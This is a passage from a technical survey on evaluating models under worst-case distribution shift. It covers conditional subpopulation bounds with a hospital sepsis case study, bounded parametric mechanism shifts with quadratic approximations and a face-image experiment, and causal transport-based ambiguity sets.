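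In the squared example, with centred variables, the linear equation for the two batches has no solution, because the second moment of $X$ is the same in both while the relation between $X$ and $Y$ reverses. Adding $X^2$ as a feature gives a unique solution, the correct function, but the set then no longer describes interventions. It includes a shift of 3 in $X$ only once γ reaches about 53, a value that an analyst who didn't know the system could not have worked out.

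The penalty based on predicted values also has a worst-case theorem for nonlinear predictors, including neural networks. Its objective equals the maximum, over reweightings of the training data, of the risk minus a term that grows with the size of the reweighting. The reweightings change how often each predicted value occurs but leave the distribution of $Y$ given $X$ unchanged. When the penalty is large, some of these reweightings have negative weights, and the objective is then an upper bound for those that are genuine probability distributions.

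*Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* tested a small network on a nonlinear system under harder conditions, changing how the target affected one of its consequences. Such changes alter the distribution of $Y$ given $X$, so that theorem does not cover them. Without the penalty, the network's mean squared error rose from 0.50 with no shift to 5.01 under the strongest shift. With the penalty weight that had the lowest worst-case error, it rose from 1.46 to 2.30. The causal function has an error of about 1 with or without the shift, so the network had recovered only part of that function.

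## Changing one mechanism: the worst conditional subpopulation

A hospital that buys a finished diagnostic model can't choose its coefficients, and the model is often a forest of decision trees, for which the anchor theorem does not hold. The hospital may still want to know how badly the model would do if one of the hospital's practices changed. Subbaswamy and colleagues estimate this from a single hospital's records. Their method uses only the model's loss on each record, so it works for any kind of model and doesn't require the system to be linear. However, it can only reweight cases already in the records.

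### Which variables may move

The analyst first sorts the variables into three groups. The *immutable* variables $Z$ keep their distribution. The *mutable* variables $W$ may change their distribution given $Z$. The remaining variables $V$ respond to both as they did before. The joint distribution then splits into

$$P(Z)\;P(W\mid Z)\;P(V\mid W,Z),$$

and a shift replaces only the middle factor, by some $Q(W\mid Z)$. In the test-ordering example, $W$ records whether the doctor ordered the test, $Z$ contains age, sex and disease status (the target $Y$), and $V$ includes the test result. If $Z$ is empty and $W$ contains all the features, the method covers the usual case in which only the distribution of the features shifts.

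The analyst also chooses a proportion $1-\alpha$. The *worst $(1-\alpha)$-subsample* is the part of the population, of that size, on which the model has the highest expected loss, provided that the selection depends only on $W$ and $Z$ and leaves the distribution of $Z$ unchanged. Let $\mu(W,Z)$ be the model's expected loss given $W$ and $Z$, and let $h(W,Z)$, a number between 0 and 1, be the probability of keeping a case. The worst-case risk is

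$$R_\alpha=\sup_h\ \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[h(W,Z)\,\mu(W,Z)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[h(W,Z)\mid Z]=1-\alpha.$$

The constraint requires selecting the same fraction of every patient group. Within a group of, say, 80-year-old men with sepsis, the selection can over-represent those who had the test or those who did not, but it cannot over-represent the group as a whole. It also cannot depend on the recorded error, because it would then pick out the misdiagnosed patients, which would change the last factor too.

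The proportion also limits how far the mechanism can move. In any patient group, no value of $W$ can become more than $1/(1-\alpha)$ times as probable as before. With $1-\alpha=0.5$, the probabilities of ordering and not ordering a test can each at most double.

### From the dual formula to an interval

Searching over all selection rules $h$ looks difficult, but one line of algebra removes them. Fix a patient group $Z=z$ and take any number $\eta$. Since $h$ averages $1-\alpha$ in this group,

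$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[h\mu\mid z]}{1-\alpha}=\eta+\frac{\mathbb{E}[h(\mu-\eta)\mid z]}{1-\alpha}\le\eta+\frac{\mathbb{E}[(\mu-\eta)_+\mid z]}{1-\alpha},$$

where $(x)_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and zero otherwise. The two sides are equal if $\eta$ is the α-quantile of the expected loss in the group and $h$ keeps the cases above it. Averaging over the groups gives the dual formula

$$R_\alpha=\min_{\eta(\cdot)}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\eta(Z)+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\big(\mu(W,Z)-\eta(Z)\big)_+\Big].$$

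This is the tail average from CVaR anchor regression again, except that it applies within each patient group and to expected losses.

The analyst has to estimate both $\mu$ and $\eta$. The procedure splits the evaluation data into several folds. For each fold, it uses the other folds to fit a model $\hat\mu$ that predicts the loss from $W$ and $Z$, and then a quantile regression $\hat\eta$ that predicts the α-quantile of $\hat\mu$ from $Z$. It selects a record in the held-out fold ($\hat h=1$) if the record's predicted loss exceeds the predicted quantile.

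Plugging $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\eta$ straight into the dual formula can give a badly biased answer, because flexible machine-learning models converge slowly and smooth away extremes. Subbaswamy and colleagues therefore add a correction for the gap between the recorded loss $\ell$ and its prediction:

$$\hat R_\alpha=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\Big[\hat\eta_i+\frac{(\hat\mu_i-\hat\eta_i)_+}{1-\alpha}+\frac{\hat h_i(\ell_i-\hat\mu_i)}{1-\alpha}\Big].$$

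For a selected record $\hat\mu_i$ cancels, and the sum simplifies to

$$\hat R_\alpha=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\Big[\hat\eta_i+\frac{\hat h_i(\ell_i-\hat\eta_i)}{1-\alpha}\Big].$$

The predicted loss now only determines which records are used. If the rule selects exactly a share $1-\alpha$ of every group, $\hat\eta$ cancels as well, and the estimate is the average recorded loss of the selected patients. A small error in $\hat\mu$ changes the selection only near the cut-off, where swapping one patient for another barely changes the average.

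By the main theorem, the estimate is approximately normal around the true worst-case risk, with an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$. This holds even if the two fitted models converge more slowly, as long as their errors shrink faster than $N^{-1/3}$. A 95 percent confidence interval is $\hat R_\alpha\pm1.96\,\hat\sigma/\sqrt N$, where $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the terms in the sum.

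The theorem also requires the expected losses to vary continuously around the cut-off. A yes-or-no test order produces only two expected losses in each patient group, so many records tie. Adding random noise between 0 and a small ε breaks the ties and raises the worst-case risk by at most ε.

By the inequality above, any function η gives an upper bound on the worst-case risk, so in a large sample a poor quantile model alone only loosens the bound. A poor loss model, however, can select the wrong patients and make the estimate too low. Subbaswamy and colleagues warn of this for small subsamples, where a regularised model may smooth over rare groups with high losses. The variance also grows with $1/(1-\alpha)^2$. The upper end of the interval is therefore a better certificate than the estimate, though it too relies on the loss model.

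### When the subsample describes a policy

The worst subsample describes a change in hospital policy only if $Z$ contains the right variables. If the data contain every common cause, $Z$ only needs to include all variables that $W$ does not affect. A new $Q(W\mid Z)$ then corresponds to replacing the equation that generates $W$. Adding an irrelevant variable to $Z$ preserves this interpretation as long as that variable precedes $W$ in the causal order.

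Hidden causes make the choice of $Z$ harder. If the analyst can draw a graph that marks which pairs of variables share a hidden cause, $Z$ must contain every variable connected to $W$ by a chain of such pairs, as well as the direct causes of $W$ and of those variables. This helps only if all the variables in $Z$ precede $W$. When a hidden factor directly affects both the test order and one of its consequences, adjusting for recorded variables cannot remove the factor's influence.

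For example, doctors may order a test for patients who look pale, but nobody records paleness. The tested patients in the data are then paler than other patients of the same age, sex and disease status. A subsample with twice as many tests contains twice as many pale patients. A hospital that actually doubled its testing would also reach patients who look healthier, and their results would probably be milder.

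The data also limit which policies the method can consider. The method can raise the rate of an event that occurs in the records, but it can't introduce a new one. If the hospital never tests patients under 20, reweighting its records can't represent a policy of testing them. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of an intensive care unit, where some events occur that never occur in an emergency department, so emergency records can't show how a model would perform in intensive care.

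### Sepsis at two hospitals

Subbaswamy and colleagues applied the method to models that diagnose sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The data covered 278,947 emergency department encounters at Hospital A, 2.1 percent of them with sepsis. They held out 10,000 patients for evaluation and trained a random forest on the rest, using 17 features covering vital signs, laboratory tests and demographics. They kept disease status, age and sex fixed, allowed test ordering to change, and measured performance by accuracy.

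Records from a second hospital in the same network, Hospital B, allowed a comparison with a real shift. Its patients were similar to Hospital A's, but it ordered lactate tests for 23 percent of them, compared with 11 percent at Hospital A. In the worst-case subsamples from Hospital A, the ordering rate rose as the subsample shrank, reaching 23 percent at $1-\alpha=0.39$. The model's actual accuracy at Hospital B was close to the worst-case accuracy estimated at this proportion and well inside the estimate's 95 percent interval.

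This is encouraging, but the comparison relied on Hospital B's known ordering rate to pick the proportion. That rate is easy to get, since a hospital can count its test orders without knowing any diagnoses, but using it requires having a particular hospital in mind. Matching the average rate also doesn't guarantee that the shift set contains Hospital B. If ordering had risen by the same factor in every patient group, about 2.1, a proportion of 0.48 would have been small enough. If it rose more than 2.6-fold in any group, Hospital B lies outside the set even at a proportion of 0.39.

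Sepsis was also more prevalent in Hospital B, at 2.8 percent compared with 2.1 percent in Hospital A. The shift set holds prevalence fixed, so it excludes this change, which may explain part of the drop in accuracy. Accuracy depends on prevalence because even a rule that never diagnoses sepsis is right for 97.9 percent of patients at Hospital A and 97.2 percent at Hospital B.

The choice of $Z$ is also open to question. In the study's causal graph, test orders depend only on disease status and demographics, but doctors probably also consider temperature and heart rate, which are among the model's features. If they do, a subsample with more test orders also contains more patients with abnormal vital signs, which a change in ordering policy would not cause.

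The study also compared the random forest with a second one, trained to be stable when ordering changes. Its training weighted each record by the inverse of the estimated probability of its test-ordering pattern, which makes test orders look roughly random with respect to disease and demographics. The stable model did increasingly better than the first as the subsamples shrank, but the difference was statistically significant only at proportions of 0.1 or less. If the evaluation sample had the hospital's usual sepsis rate, a subsample at proportion 0.1 would contain about 21 patients with sepsis.

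The ordinary random forest was still significantly more accurate than qSOFA, a simple bedside warning score, on subsamples chosen to make the forest perform as badly as possible. This speaks in the forest's favour, but accuracy counts a false alarm and a missed case of sepsis as equally bad, which few hospitals would do. *Decision-Focused Evaluation of Worst-Case Distribution Shift* (2024) finds in its experiments that a distribution worst for accuracy or a similar loss was not necessarily worst for a decision such as which $k$ people should receive a scarce resource. Judging the decision by the simpler loss can therefore underestimate how bad the outcome may be.

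The most useful result for a hospital may be the description of the worst subsamples. The correlation between sepsis and test orders weakened as these subsamples got smaller. Subbaswamy and colleagues conclude that the random forest will do worse in hospitals that test widely instead of selectively, although even doubling the ordering rate reduced its accuracy only slightly.

### A radius inside the mechanism

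The main criticism comes from Thams and colleagues, who constructed an example small enough to solve by hand. Half the patients are sick. Doctors test 27 percent of the healthy and 73 percent of the sick, and the test result is normally distributed with variance 1 and mean 0.5 for the sick and −0.5 for the healthy. The model diagnoses every untested patient as healthy. For tested patients it uses the result but favors a diagnosis of sickness, because most tested patients are sick. It is right for 75 percent of patients, but it misdiagnoses 69 percent of the tested healthy patients and all of the untested sick ones.

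At $1-\alpha=0.5$, the worst subsample contains 50 of every 100 healthy patients: all 27 who had the test, for whom the model often errs, and 23 who did not. The testing rate among the healthy is now 27/50, or 54 percent. Of every 100 sick patients, the subsample contains the 27 without a test and 23 with one, so their testing rate is 46 percent. The table repeats the calculation for other proportions, with accuracies calculated from the example's equations.

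| Proportion $1-\alpha$ | $\ln\frac{1}{1-\alpha}$ | Healthy patients tested | Sick patients tested | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 27% | 73% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 34% | 66% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 54% | 46% | 53% |
| 0.39 | 0.94 | 69% | 31% | 41% |
| 0.27 | 1.31 | 100% | 0% | 16% |

At $1-\alpha=0.5$, doctors already test healthy patients more often than sick ones. At 0.27, they test every healthy patient and no sick ones. No hospital works like this, but an analyst who hadn't done the calculation couldn't tell from the number 0.27 that it implies such testing.

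The second column shows why this resembles the problem with balls. Subbaswamy and colleagues show that their set is itself a ball of radius $\ln\frac{1}{1-\alpha}$, where distance is the logarithm of the largest ratio between new and old probabilities. Holding $Z$ fixed prevents the adversary from changing the age distribution or the prevalence of disease. But within the mechanism that may change, the analyst again controls only a single number, which limits the size of the shift but not its direction.

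A set large enough to include a reasonable policy can also include an absurd one. Suppose a hospital plans to test everybody, which raises the testing rate of healthy patients from 27 to 100 percent. To include this policy, the set must have a proportion of about 0.27, and it then also includes the complete reversal. The model's accuracy would be 62 percent if everyone were tested, but its worst-case accuracy over the set is 16 percent.

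Matching the proportion to a known ordering rate, as in the sepsis study, does not work here either. The overall testing rate is 50 percent in every row of the table, because the worst-case shift increases testing of healthy patients and correspondingly reduces testing of sick ones. Knowing a second hospital's overall rate would therefore not help determine which row applies.

Thams and colleagues regard their own approach as complementary. It bounds chosen parameters of the mechanism, such as a common change in testing rates for sick and healthy patients, so the analyst can exclude a reversal. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024), which studies subpopulations defined by any chosen variables, describes a similar weakness of its own method. A guarantee over arbitrary subpopulations may be too conservative when the variables have a natural geometry, such as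 age, because a real shift rarely affects patients aged 61 and spares those aged 62.

### Other conditional sets, and choosing a loss first

Later work has improved the estimation of worst-case conditional shifts, but the analyst still has to choose the size of the shift. *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2024) studies rules for choosing an action, such as which job-counselling programme to offer an unemployed person. The paper holds the distribution of the features $X$ fixed and lets the distribution of outcomes given $X$ move within a Kullback-Leibler ball of radius δ at every value of $X$. It does so because an analyst can often observe a shift in $X$ at the new site and correct for it, but can't detect a shift in the outcomes given $X$ until outcomes arrive.

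Their estimator similarly fits functions from a dual formula and corrects for bias, and its error is approximately normal. It stays reliable if either the model of how past actions were chosen or the model of the corrected loss converges slowly, provided the other converges fast enough. The analyst must specify the radius δ in advance. In a simulation with 19,500 training cases, the estimated worst-case reward of the learned rule fell from 0.231 at δ = 0.05 to 0.168 at δ = 0.1 and 0.083 at δ = 0.2, a total drop of almost two-thirds.

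At δ = 0.1, an existing method designed for shifts in the whole joint distribution achieved only 0.062 by the same measure. When Wang and colleagues drew shifts of the same size at random and recorded the worst rewards, the advantage was much smaller, at 0.217 against 0.202. In the testing example, a ball with δ = 0.2 around each ordering rate would let testing of the healthy rise from 27 to 57 percent, slightly further than $1-\alpha=0.5$ does.

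The analyst can instead fix the tolerable loss first and find the shift size at which the model exceeds it, as with the breaking strength in anchor regression. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (2024) does this for two kinds of change at once, corrupted data and shifts between subpopulations. It compared three neural networks at a risk threshold of 3.0 and found both robust training methods more stable than ordinary training. Training on adversarially altered inputs did better against corruption, and training that gives more weight to large losses did better against subpopulation shifts. The analyst doesn't have to choose a radius but must decide how much each kind of change counts, and that decision can change which model looks more stable.

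*A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* (Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues, 2024) also starts from a threshold. The paper evaluates a model that warns of deterioration in hospital patients, using 60,998 encounters at five hospitals. The measure is the AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random patient who deteriorates above a random one who does not. The threshold was 0.944, the AUROC of a simpler baseline model. The evaluated model's AUROC was 0.986 on the full data and 0.919 on the worst 5 percent, which the method selected by expected loss given 91 patient characteristics. It fell below the threshold when the worst subset was about 10 percent of the data or less.

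This analysis held no variables fixed, so it concerns changes in the mix of patients and doesn't isolate a mechanism. Its last step, which would be just as useful for a conditional shift, used a rule-learning algorithm to turn the worst 10 percent into 13 short descriptions. One was "anemia and nonspecific lung disease", a group of 562 patients with an AUROC of 0.81. A clinician can judge whether a hospital is likely to see many more such patients, but it is hard to judge whether a subset fraction of 0.1 is plausible.

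## Changing one mechanism: bounded parametric shifts

Thams and colleagues build their shift set from judgements such as how far a hospital could cut its testing, which a clinician may be able to make even without knowing whether a subset fraction of 0.1 is plausible. The analyst writes a formula for how a mechanism may change, with a few adjustable numbers, and sets limits on those numbers. The adversary can only choose values within these limits, whereas in the method of Subbaswamy and colleagues it can select any patients within each group.

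### Moving the log-odds of a test

Let $W$ be the variable whose mechanism changes and $Z$ the variables that the mechanism depends on. The conditional distribution must have *exponential-family* form:

$$P(W\mid Z)=g(W)\exp\big(\eta(Z)^\top T(W)-h(\eta(Z))\big).$$

$T(W)$ is a summary of $W$, $g$ is a fixed function, and $h$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The *natural parameter* $\eta(Z)$ may depend on $Z$ in any way. For a yes-or-no variable such as a test order, $T(W)=W$ and $\eta$ is the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Every yes-or-no or categorical mechanism fits this form. The form is restrictive for continuous variables, but it includes the Gaussian and gamma distributions.

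A shift adds a function $s(Z;\delta)$ to the natural parameter,

$$\eta_\delta(Z)=\eta(Z)+s(Z;\delta),\qquad s(Z;0)=0,$$

and leaves every other mechanism alone. The shift set contains the distributions for all $\delta$ within some limit, such as $\|\delta\|\le\lambda$. Several mechanisms can move at once, each with its own formula.

In the testing example that Thams and colleagues solved by hand, doctors test 27 percent of the healthy and 73 percent of the sick, which are log-odds of −1 and 1. The simplest shift function is $s=\delta$, which adds the same amount to everyone's log-odds. With $\delta=1$, the log-odds become 0 and 2, and the testing rates rise to 50 and 88 percent. A second parameter could let the rate for the sick move separately, and a third could let the shift vary with age.

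The same shift in log-odds can be moderate for both common and rare events. Adding 0.5 to the log-odds raises a probability of 60 percent to 71 percent, and a probability of 1 in 10,000 to about 1.6 in 10,000. Adding ten percentage points would be a moderate change to the first probability but would increase the second about a thousandfold. Few clinicians think in log-odds, but Thams and colleagues prove that each uniform shift of a yes-or-no variable corresponds to exactly one overall rate, so a clinician can name the rate and leave the conversion to software. In the example, a fall in overall testing from 50 to 30 percent corresponds to a δ of about −1.05.

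Thams and colleagues imagine the analyst and the clinicians choosing the set of shifts in rounds. They start with no limits, and the worst case is a complete reversal of testing, with an accuracy of 16 percent. The clinicians reject it. The analyst then limits the extra change for sick patients to between −1 and 1. The worst case becomes a hospital that tests nobody, with an accuracy of 50 percent, and the clinicians may well reject that too. In the third round they allow only uniform shifts, with δ between −1.05 and 1.05, and the worst-case accuracy is 69 percent, compared with 75 percent in training.

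This is easier to discuss than a subset fraction because each round ends with two testing rates that a clinician can look at. The danger is that the people trimming the set can see the accuracy rise as they do so, and the final set leaves out the policy of testing everybody, under which the model's accuracy is 62 percent.

### Reweighting, and why it breaks down

The shifted distribution gives probability to the same cases as the training distribution, only in different proportions. The loss under a shift is therefore a weighted average of the losses already recorded, with weights

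$$w_\delta=\exp\big(s(Z;\delta)^\top T(W)+h(\eta(Z))-h(\eta(Z)+s(Z;\delta))\big).$$

For a test order, $h(\eta)=\ln(1+e^\eta)$, and the weight is the new probability of the doctor's decision divided by the old one. At $\delta=1$, a healthy patient with a test order has weight 1.86, and a sick patient without one has weight 0.44. The calculation again needs only the loss on each record, plus a model of the mechanism that shifts.

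With a single yes-or-no mechanism, the weights stay moderate. A tested healthy patient never has a weight above 3.7, however large δ becomes. With a continuous variable, the weights can grow much larger. If $X$ is standard normal and its mean moves to δ, the weight is $\exp(\delta X-\delta^2/2)$. At $\delta=3$, a typical record with $X=0$ has weight 0.01 and a record with $X=3$ has weight 90. Only about one record in 740 lies beyond 3, so the estimate depends mostly on a handful of records.

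Thams and colleagues work out the variance for the simplest possible case, where the quantity to estimate is the mean of $X$ itself. With $n$ records it is

$$\frac{e^{\delta^2}(1+4\delta^2)-\delta^2}{n}.$$

To get a standard error of 0.1 at $\delta=3$, an analyst would need about 30 million records.

Besides evaluating a given shift, the analyst wants to find the worst one. The reweighted loss can have many local maxima as a function of δ, and finding the largest is hard in general.

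### A quadratic surface made of covariances

The alternative is to describe how the loss starts to change near the training distribution and extrapolate from there. Take $s=\delta$ with a single parameter. In an exponential family the derivative of $h$ is the mean of $T$, so

$$\frac{d}{d\delta}\ln P_\delta(W\mid Z)=T(W)-\mathbb{E}_\delta[T(W)\mid Z].$$

Differentiating the expected loss multiplies it by this deviation inside the expectation. At $\delta=0$ the slope is

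$$G=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\,(T-\mathbb{E}[T\mid Z])\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{cov}(\ell,T\mid Z)\big].$$

If patients with tests have higher losses than patients of the same kind without them, more testing raises the average loss. Differentiating once more gives the curvature,

$$K=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{cov}\big(\ell,(T-\mathbb{E}[T\mid Z])^2\mid Z\big)\big],$$

and the second-order, or Taylor, approximation is

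$$\mathbb{E}_\delta[\ell]\approx\mathbb{E}[\ell]+G\delta+\tfrac12K\delta^2.$$

With several parameters, $G$ becomes a vector and $K$ a matrix. When two mechanisms shift, the entry of $K$ for that pair is the covariance of the loss with the product of the two deviations.

All of these are averages over the training distribution. The analyst estimates them without weights by fitting one regression that predicts the loss from $Z$ and another that predicts $T$ from $Z$, then averaging products of the residuals. For the shifted mean, the variance grows like $\delta^4$ instead of exponentially, and a standard error of 0.1 at $\delta=3$ requires about 35,000 records.

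The table compares the true accuracy in the testing example with the approximation, both worked out from the example's equations for a uniform shift.

| δ | Healthy tested | Sick tested | True accuracy | Second-order approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1% | 5% | 52.0% | 6.3% |
| −2 | 5% | 27% | 60.9% | 55.3% |
| −1 | 12% | 50% | 69.2% | 68.7% |
| 0 | 27% | 73% | 74.8% | 74.8% |
| 1 | 50% | 88% | 73.8% | 73.5% |
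| 2 | 73% | 95% | 69.2% | 64.8% |
| 4 | 95% | 99% | 63.4% | 25.3% |

Up to a shift of 1 in either direction, the two agree to within half a point. In both, a cut in testing hurts more than an equal rise, so the approximation puts the worst case at the correct end of the range. At a shift of −4 the approximation is useless, because a parabola doesn't level off the way testing rates do near 0 and 100 percent.

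### How wrong the approximation can be

The approximation overestimates the risk in this example, but it can also underestimate it. Let $X$ be standard normal, let $Y=X^2+\varepsilon$ with noise of variance 1, and let the predictor always output 1. If the mean of $X$ shifts to $\delta$, the true risk is $3+4\delta^2+\delta^4$, while the approximation is $3+4\delta^2$. At $\delta=2$, the approximation gives 19, but the true risk is 35. Both the approximation and reweighting also underestimated the loss in a nonlinear system that Thams and colleagues simulated.

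They bound the error with the usual remainder term of a Taylor expansion. Write $K(t\delta)$ for the curvature at a point part of the way to the shift δ. For a single parameter,

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_\delta[\ell]-\text{approximation}\big|\le\tfrac12\,\delta^2\sup_{0\le t\le1}\big|K(t\delta)-K(0)\big|.$$

In the squared example, the curvature at $\delta$ is $8+12\delta^2$, and the bound is $6\delta^4$. At $\delta=2$, the bound is 96, while the actual error is 16. Adding the bound to the approximation gives 115, a valid certificate for that shift but more than three times the true risk.

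Outside such examples, the analyst doesn't know $K(t\delta)$. It is a covariance under a shifted distribution, so estimating it from training data requires reweighting, the unstable calculation that the approximation was meant to avoid. Assumptions about how fast the model's error can change would bound it, but the guarantee would then hold only if those assumptions do. In practice, unlike anchor regression, the method estimates the worst-case risk without a proved upper bound.

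### Searching for the worst shift

With a limit on the length of δ, the approximate worst case solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\lambda}\ G^\top\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top K\delta.$$

Optimisation researchers call this the *trust-region problem*. The matrix $K$ usually has some positive eigenvalues, so the objective isn't concave, but efficient algorithms still find the global maximum. The solution satisfies

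$$(\mu I-K)\,\delta=G$$

for some number $\mu\ge0$ that is at least as large as the largest eigenvalue of $K$. If the solution lies on the boundary of the set, then outside a degenerate case the length of $(\mu I-K)^{-1}G$ falls steadily as μ rises. The search over a whole vector δ thus becomes a search for the single μ at which the length equals λ.

The same trick works for any single quadratic limit, so the analyst can allow larger shifts in some directions than in others. It doesn't work for separate limits on each parameter, like those the clinicians set in the rounds above. A computer can search a fine grid when there are two parameters, but with dozens the grid has too many points to try.

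### The case where the approximation is exact

In the linear system of anchor regression, the quadratic approximation is exact for shifts of any size. If the anchors are Gaussian and a shift moves their mean by δ, a linear predictor's residual changes in proportion to δ, so its expected square is quadratic in δ.

In the two-gene system, the covariances recover the anchor penalty. Let the batch variable $A$ be standard normal. The residual contains $(1-b)A$, and the slope $G$ is zero because $A$ has mean zero. The curvature is the covariance of the squared residual with $A^2$, which equals $2(1-b)^2$. The risk under the shift is therefore the training risk plus $(1-b)^2\delta^2$. For least squares, with $b=5/3$, a shift of 2 adds 1.78 to the risk.

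The worst case over $\delta^2 \le \lambda$ equals the anchor regression objective at strength $\gamma = 1+\lambda$. The 1 is there because the shift adds a new mean to the anchor without removing its existing variation. The argument that proves Theorem 1 therefore also shows that the trust-region solution is a certificate in this system.

Thams and colleagues suggest that one could train nonlinear models by minimising the approximate worst-case loss, much as anchor regression minimises the exact one. They leave open whether the resulting min-max problem is tractable. For now, the method evaluates trained models and can help developers choose between them. In a version of the testing example with age, the model that uses age alone outperforms the full model only if testing falls a lot. For uniform shifts of up to 1.5 in either direction, the full model has the lower worst-case loss, so a developer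 who considers larger changes implausible has a reason to keep the test results in the model.

### Thirty-one ways to change a face

To test the search against known answers, Thams and colleagues needed shifts they could carry out. They trained an image generator on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, to produce faces with chosen attributes. They drew the attributes from a causal graph they had written, in which, for example, age and gender influence baldness. They then trained a neural network to predict gender from the images. Researchers often use this task to study bias, though Thams and colleagues do not endorse it as worthwhile.

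Eight attributes could shift: age, glasses, baldness, moustache, smile, lipstick, open mouth and narrow eyes. Each had a separate parameter for every combination of its causes' values, and the vector of all 31 parameters could have a length of at most 2. In each of 100 simulations, Thams and colleagues used 1,000 images from the original distribution to search for a shift, then generated new images under the shift they found.

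Accuracy fell on average from 91.2 percent to 87.4 percent under the shifts found by the quadratic approximation, and to 88.9 percent under those found by a standard search of the reweighted loss. The approximation found the more harmful shift in 96 of the 100 simulations and took 0.01 seconds, compared with 2.14 seconds for the search.

In a typical shift, the share of older women in the simulated images who were bald rose from 4.7 to 10.9 percent, the share of older men who were bald fell from 62 to 46 percent, and fewer young women wore lipstick. This shift reduced the classifier's accuracy more than any of 400 random shifts of the same length, so the classifier evidently relied on these associations.

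The length limit is harder to interpret. A length of 2 could mean that one probability moves from 50 to 88 percent, or that all 31 parameters move by 0.36 each, which would move a probability from 50 to 59 percent. Because one number covers 31 parameters, the limit is somewhat opaque, as the ball is, but the analyst can look up every probability in the resulting shift.

Larger limits reveal more about the two searches. The table shows average accuracies in percent.

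| Length limit | Approximation's shift: true | Approximation's shift: own estimate | Reweighting's shift: true | Reweighting's shift: own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.4 | 86.3 | 88.9 | 82.1 |
| 4 | 81.2 | 79.8 | 83.0 | 67.0 |
| 6 | 73.6 | 71.1 | 74.6 | 46.3 |
| 8 | 68.1 | 60.1 | 67.0 | 26.4 |
| 10 | 64.8 | 46.6 | 59.6 | 13.0 |

At a limit of 8, the approximation's shift lowers accuracy by 23 points on average. But at limits of 8 and 10, the reweighting search finds more harmful shifts, so the approximation's shift is not the worst case. At smaller limits too, the experiment only shows which of the two searches found the more harmful shift, and a different search might have found a worse one.

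The reweighting search greatly underestimates accuracy at the shift it selects, because it looks for the δ with the lowest estimated accuracy and so tends to land where the estimate is low by chance. Thams and colleagues liken this to overfitting. When reweighting was used only to evaluate the shift found by the quadratic approximation, its estimate was within about 2 points of the truth at every limit. They therefore recommend finding the shift with the quadratic approximation and estimating the resulting accuracy by reweighting. This gives a believable estimate of the risk under one harmful shift, but the worst-case risk over the set could be higher, and a certificate would need an upper bound on it.

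### What the graph contributes

The weights, covariances and trust-region search work for any factorisation of the joint distribution, causal or not. The graph only determines whether the shift could happen.

A non-causal factorisation can distort the age distribution. Suppose half of a hospital's healthy patients are old, and doctors test 60 percent of the old ones and 20 percent of the young ones, or 40 percent overall. An analyst leaves age out of $Z$, raises the testing rate of the healthy to 80 percent, and holds the distribution of age given the test order fixed. Old people made up 75 percent of the tested and 33 percent of the untested, so they now make up 67 percent of healthy patients instead of 50. If the model errs more often on old patients, the computed loss combines the effect of the testing policy with the effect of having older patients. The causal and non-causal factorisations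 both fit the training data perfectly, so the analyst cannot detect the problem from those data.

Thams and colleagues allow an analyst who doesn't know the causal structure to compute a worst case over a non-causal factor, as long as nobody presents it as a change of mechanism. If the graph is known, the analyst may also let the shift depend on variables that did not influence $W$ before. For example, a hospital where sex plays no part in test orders could introduce a policy in which it does. The only condition is that the new arrow doesn't create a cycle, so a test order cannot start to depend on its own result.

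The paper warns of "false confidence" if the chosen shifts leave out an important real change, because the computed worst case will then look too good. A small worst-case loss also doesn't show that a model is free of problematic behaviour. Thams and colleagues mention medical-imaging models that implicitly use a patient's race, which may be wrong even where it hardly affects accuracy. The method also needs the relevant variables in the data. The face experiment held fixed the distribution of images given the attributes, so a change such as a new camera would lie outside the shift set.

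### Related stress tests from 2026

*On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) adds a constant to the label's equation in a causal model fitted to data, then searches over values of that constant to see whether recommended fairness practices still help. This is close to a one-parameter shift with $s=\delta$. The paper generates shifted data from the fitted model instead of reweighting the observed data, which avoids extreme weights but makes the result depend on every equation in the model.

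*PhysioTRACE* (2026) reweights held-out physiological recordings to change only the association between the label and the recording's source, keeping the overall frequencies of labels and sources the same. It compares three named situations rather than searching for a worst case. The association stays as in training in the first, disappears in the second and reverses in the third. A reader can understand these without a radius. But full reversal is an extreme shift, like the clinic that tests only healthy people, and the weights exist only if the data contain every required combination of label and source.

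For the same kind of change, *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) proves a guarantee that holds for shifts of any strength. Suppose the label influences the features, and a predictor would make the same prediction for a record if that record had come from another source. Its risk then stays constant however the association between source and label changes, provided the overall label frequencies stay the same. Like the causal coefficients in the linear case, such a predictor needs no bound on δ, but an analyst has to establish what it would have predicted if a record had come from another source.

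Reweighting old images cannot produce images from the new camera, so testing that shift needs a different tool. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) use causal generative models to redraw medical images as if they came from another scanner or a patient of the other recorded sex, while largely preserving the anatomy. They argue that the usual tests, such as changing the brightness, can overestimate robustness. Their own test depends on whether the generator has correctly learned how another scanner changes an image.

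Some changes arise in the software between the hospital and the model. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) calls for tests that separate a change in the population from a change in how a data pipeline produces the features, and that measure their joint effect. Pipeline tools already record many such changes, so an analyst could use the records to decide which mechanisms to shift.

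## Transport distances that follow a causal graph

The shift sets for a single mechanism either do not use a ball around the training distribution or use one only within the mechanism that changes. An analyst can also keep a ball around the whole distribution and define its distance using the causal model. A transport plan, or *coupling*, specifies where each unit of probability moves to turn one distribution into another, and the Wasserstein distance is the lowest transport cost of any plan. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport*, use a structural causal model to define both the transport cost and which plans are allowed.

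### Moving the noise instead of the data

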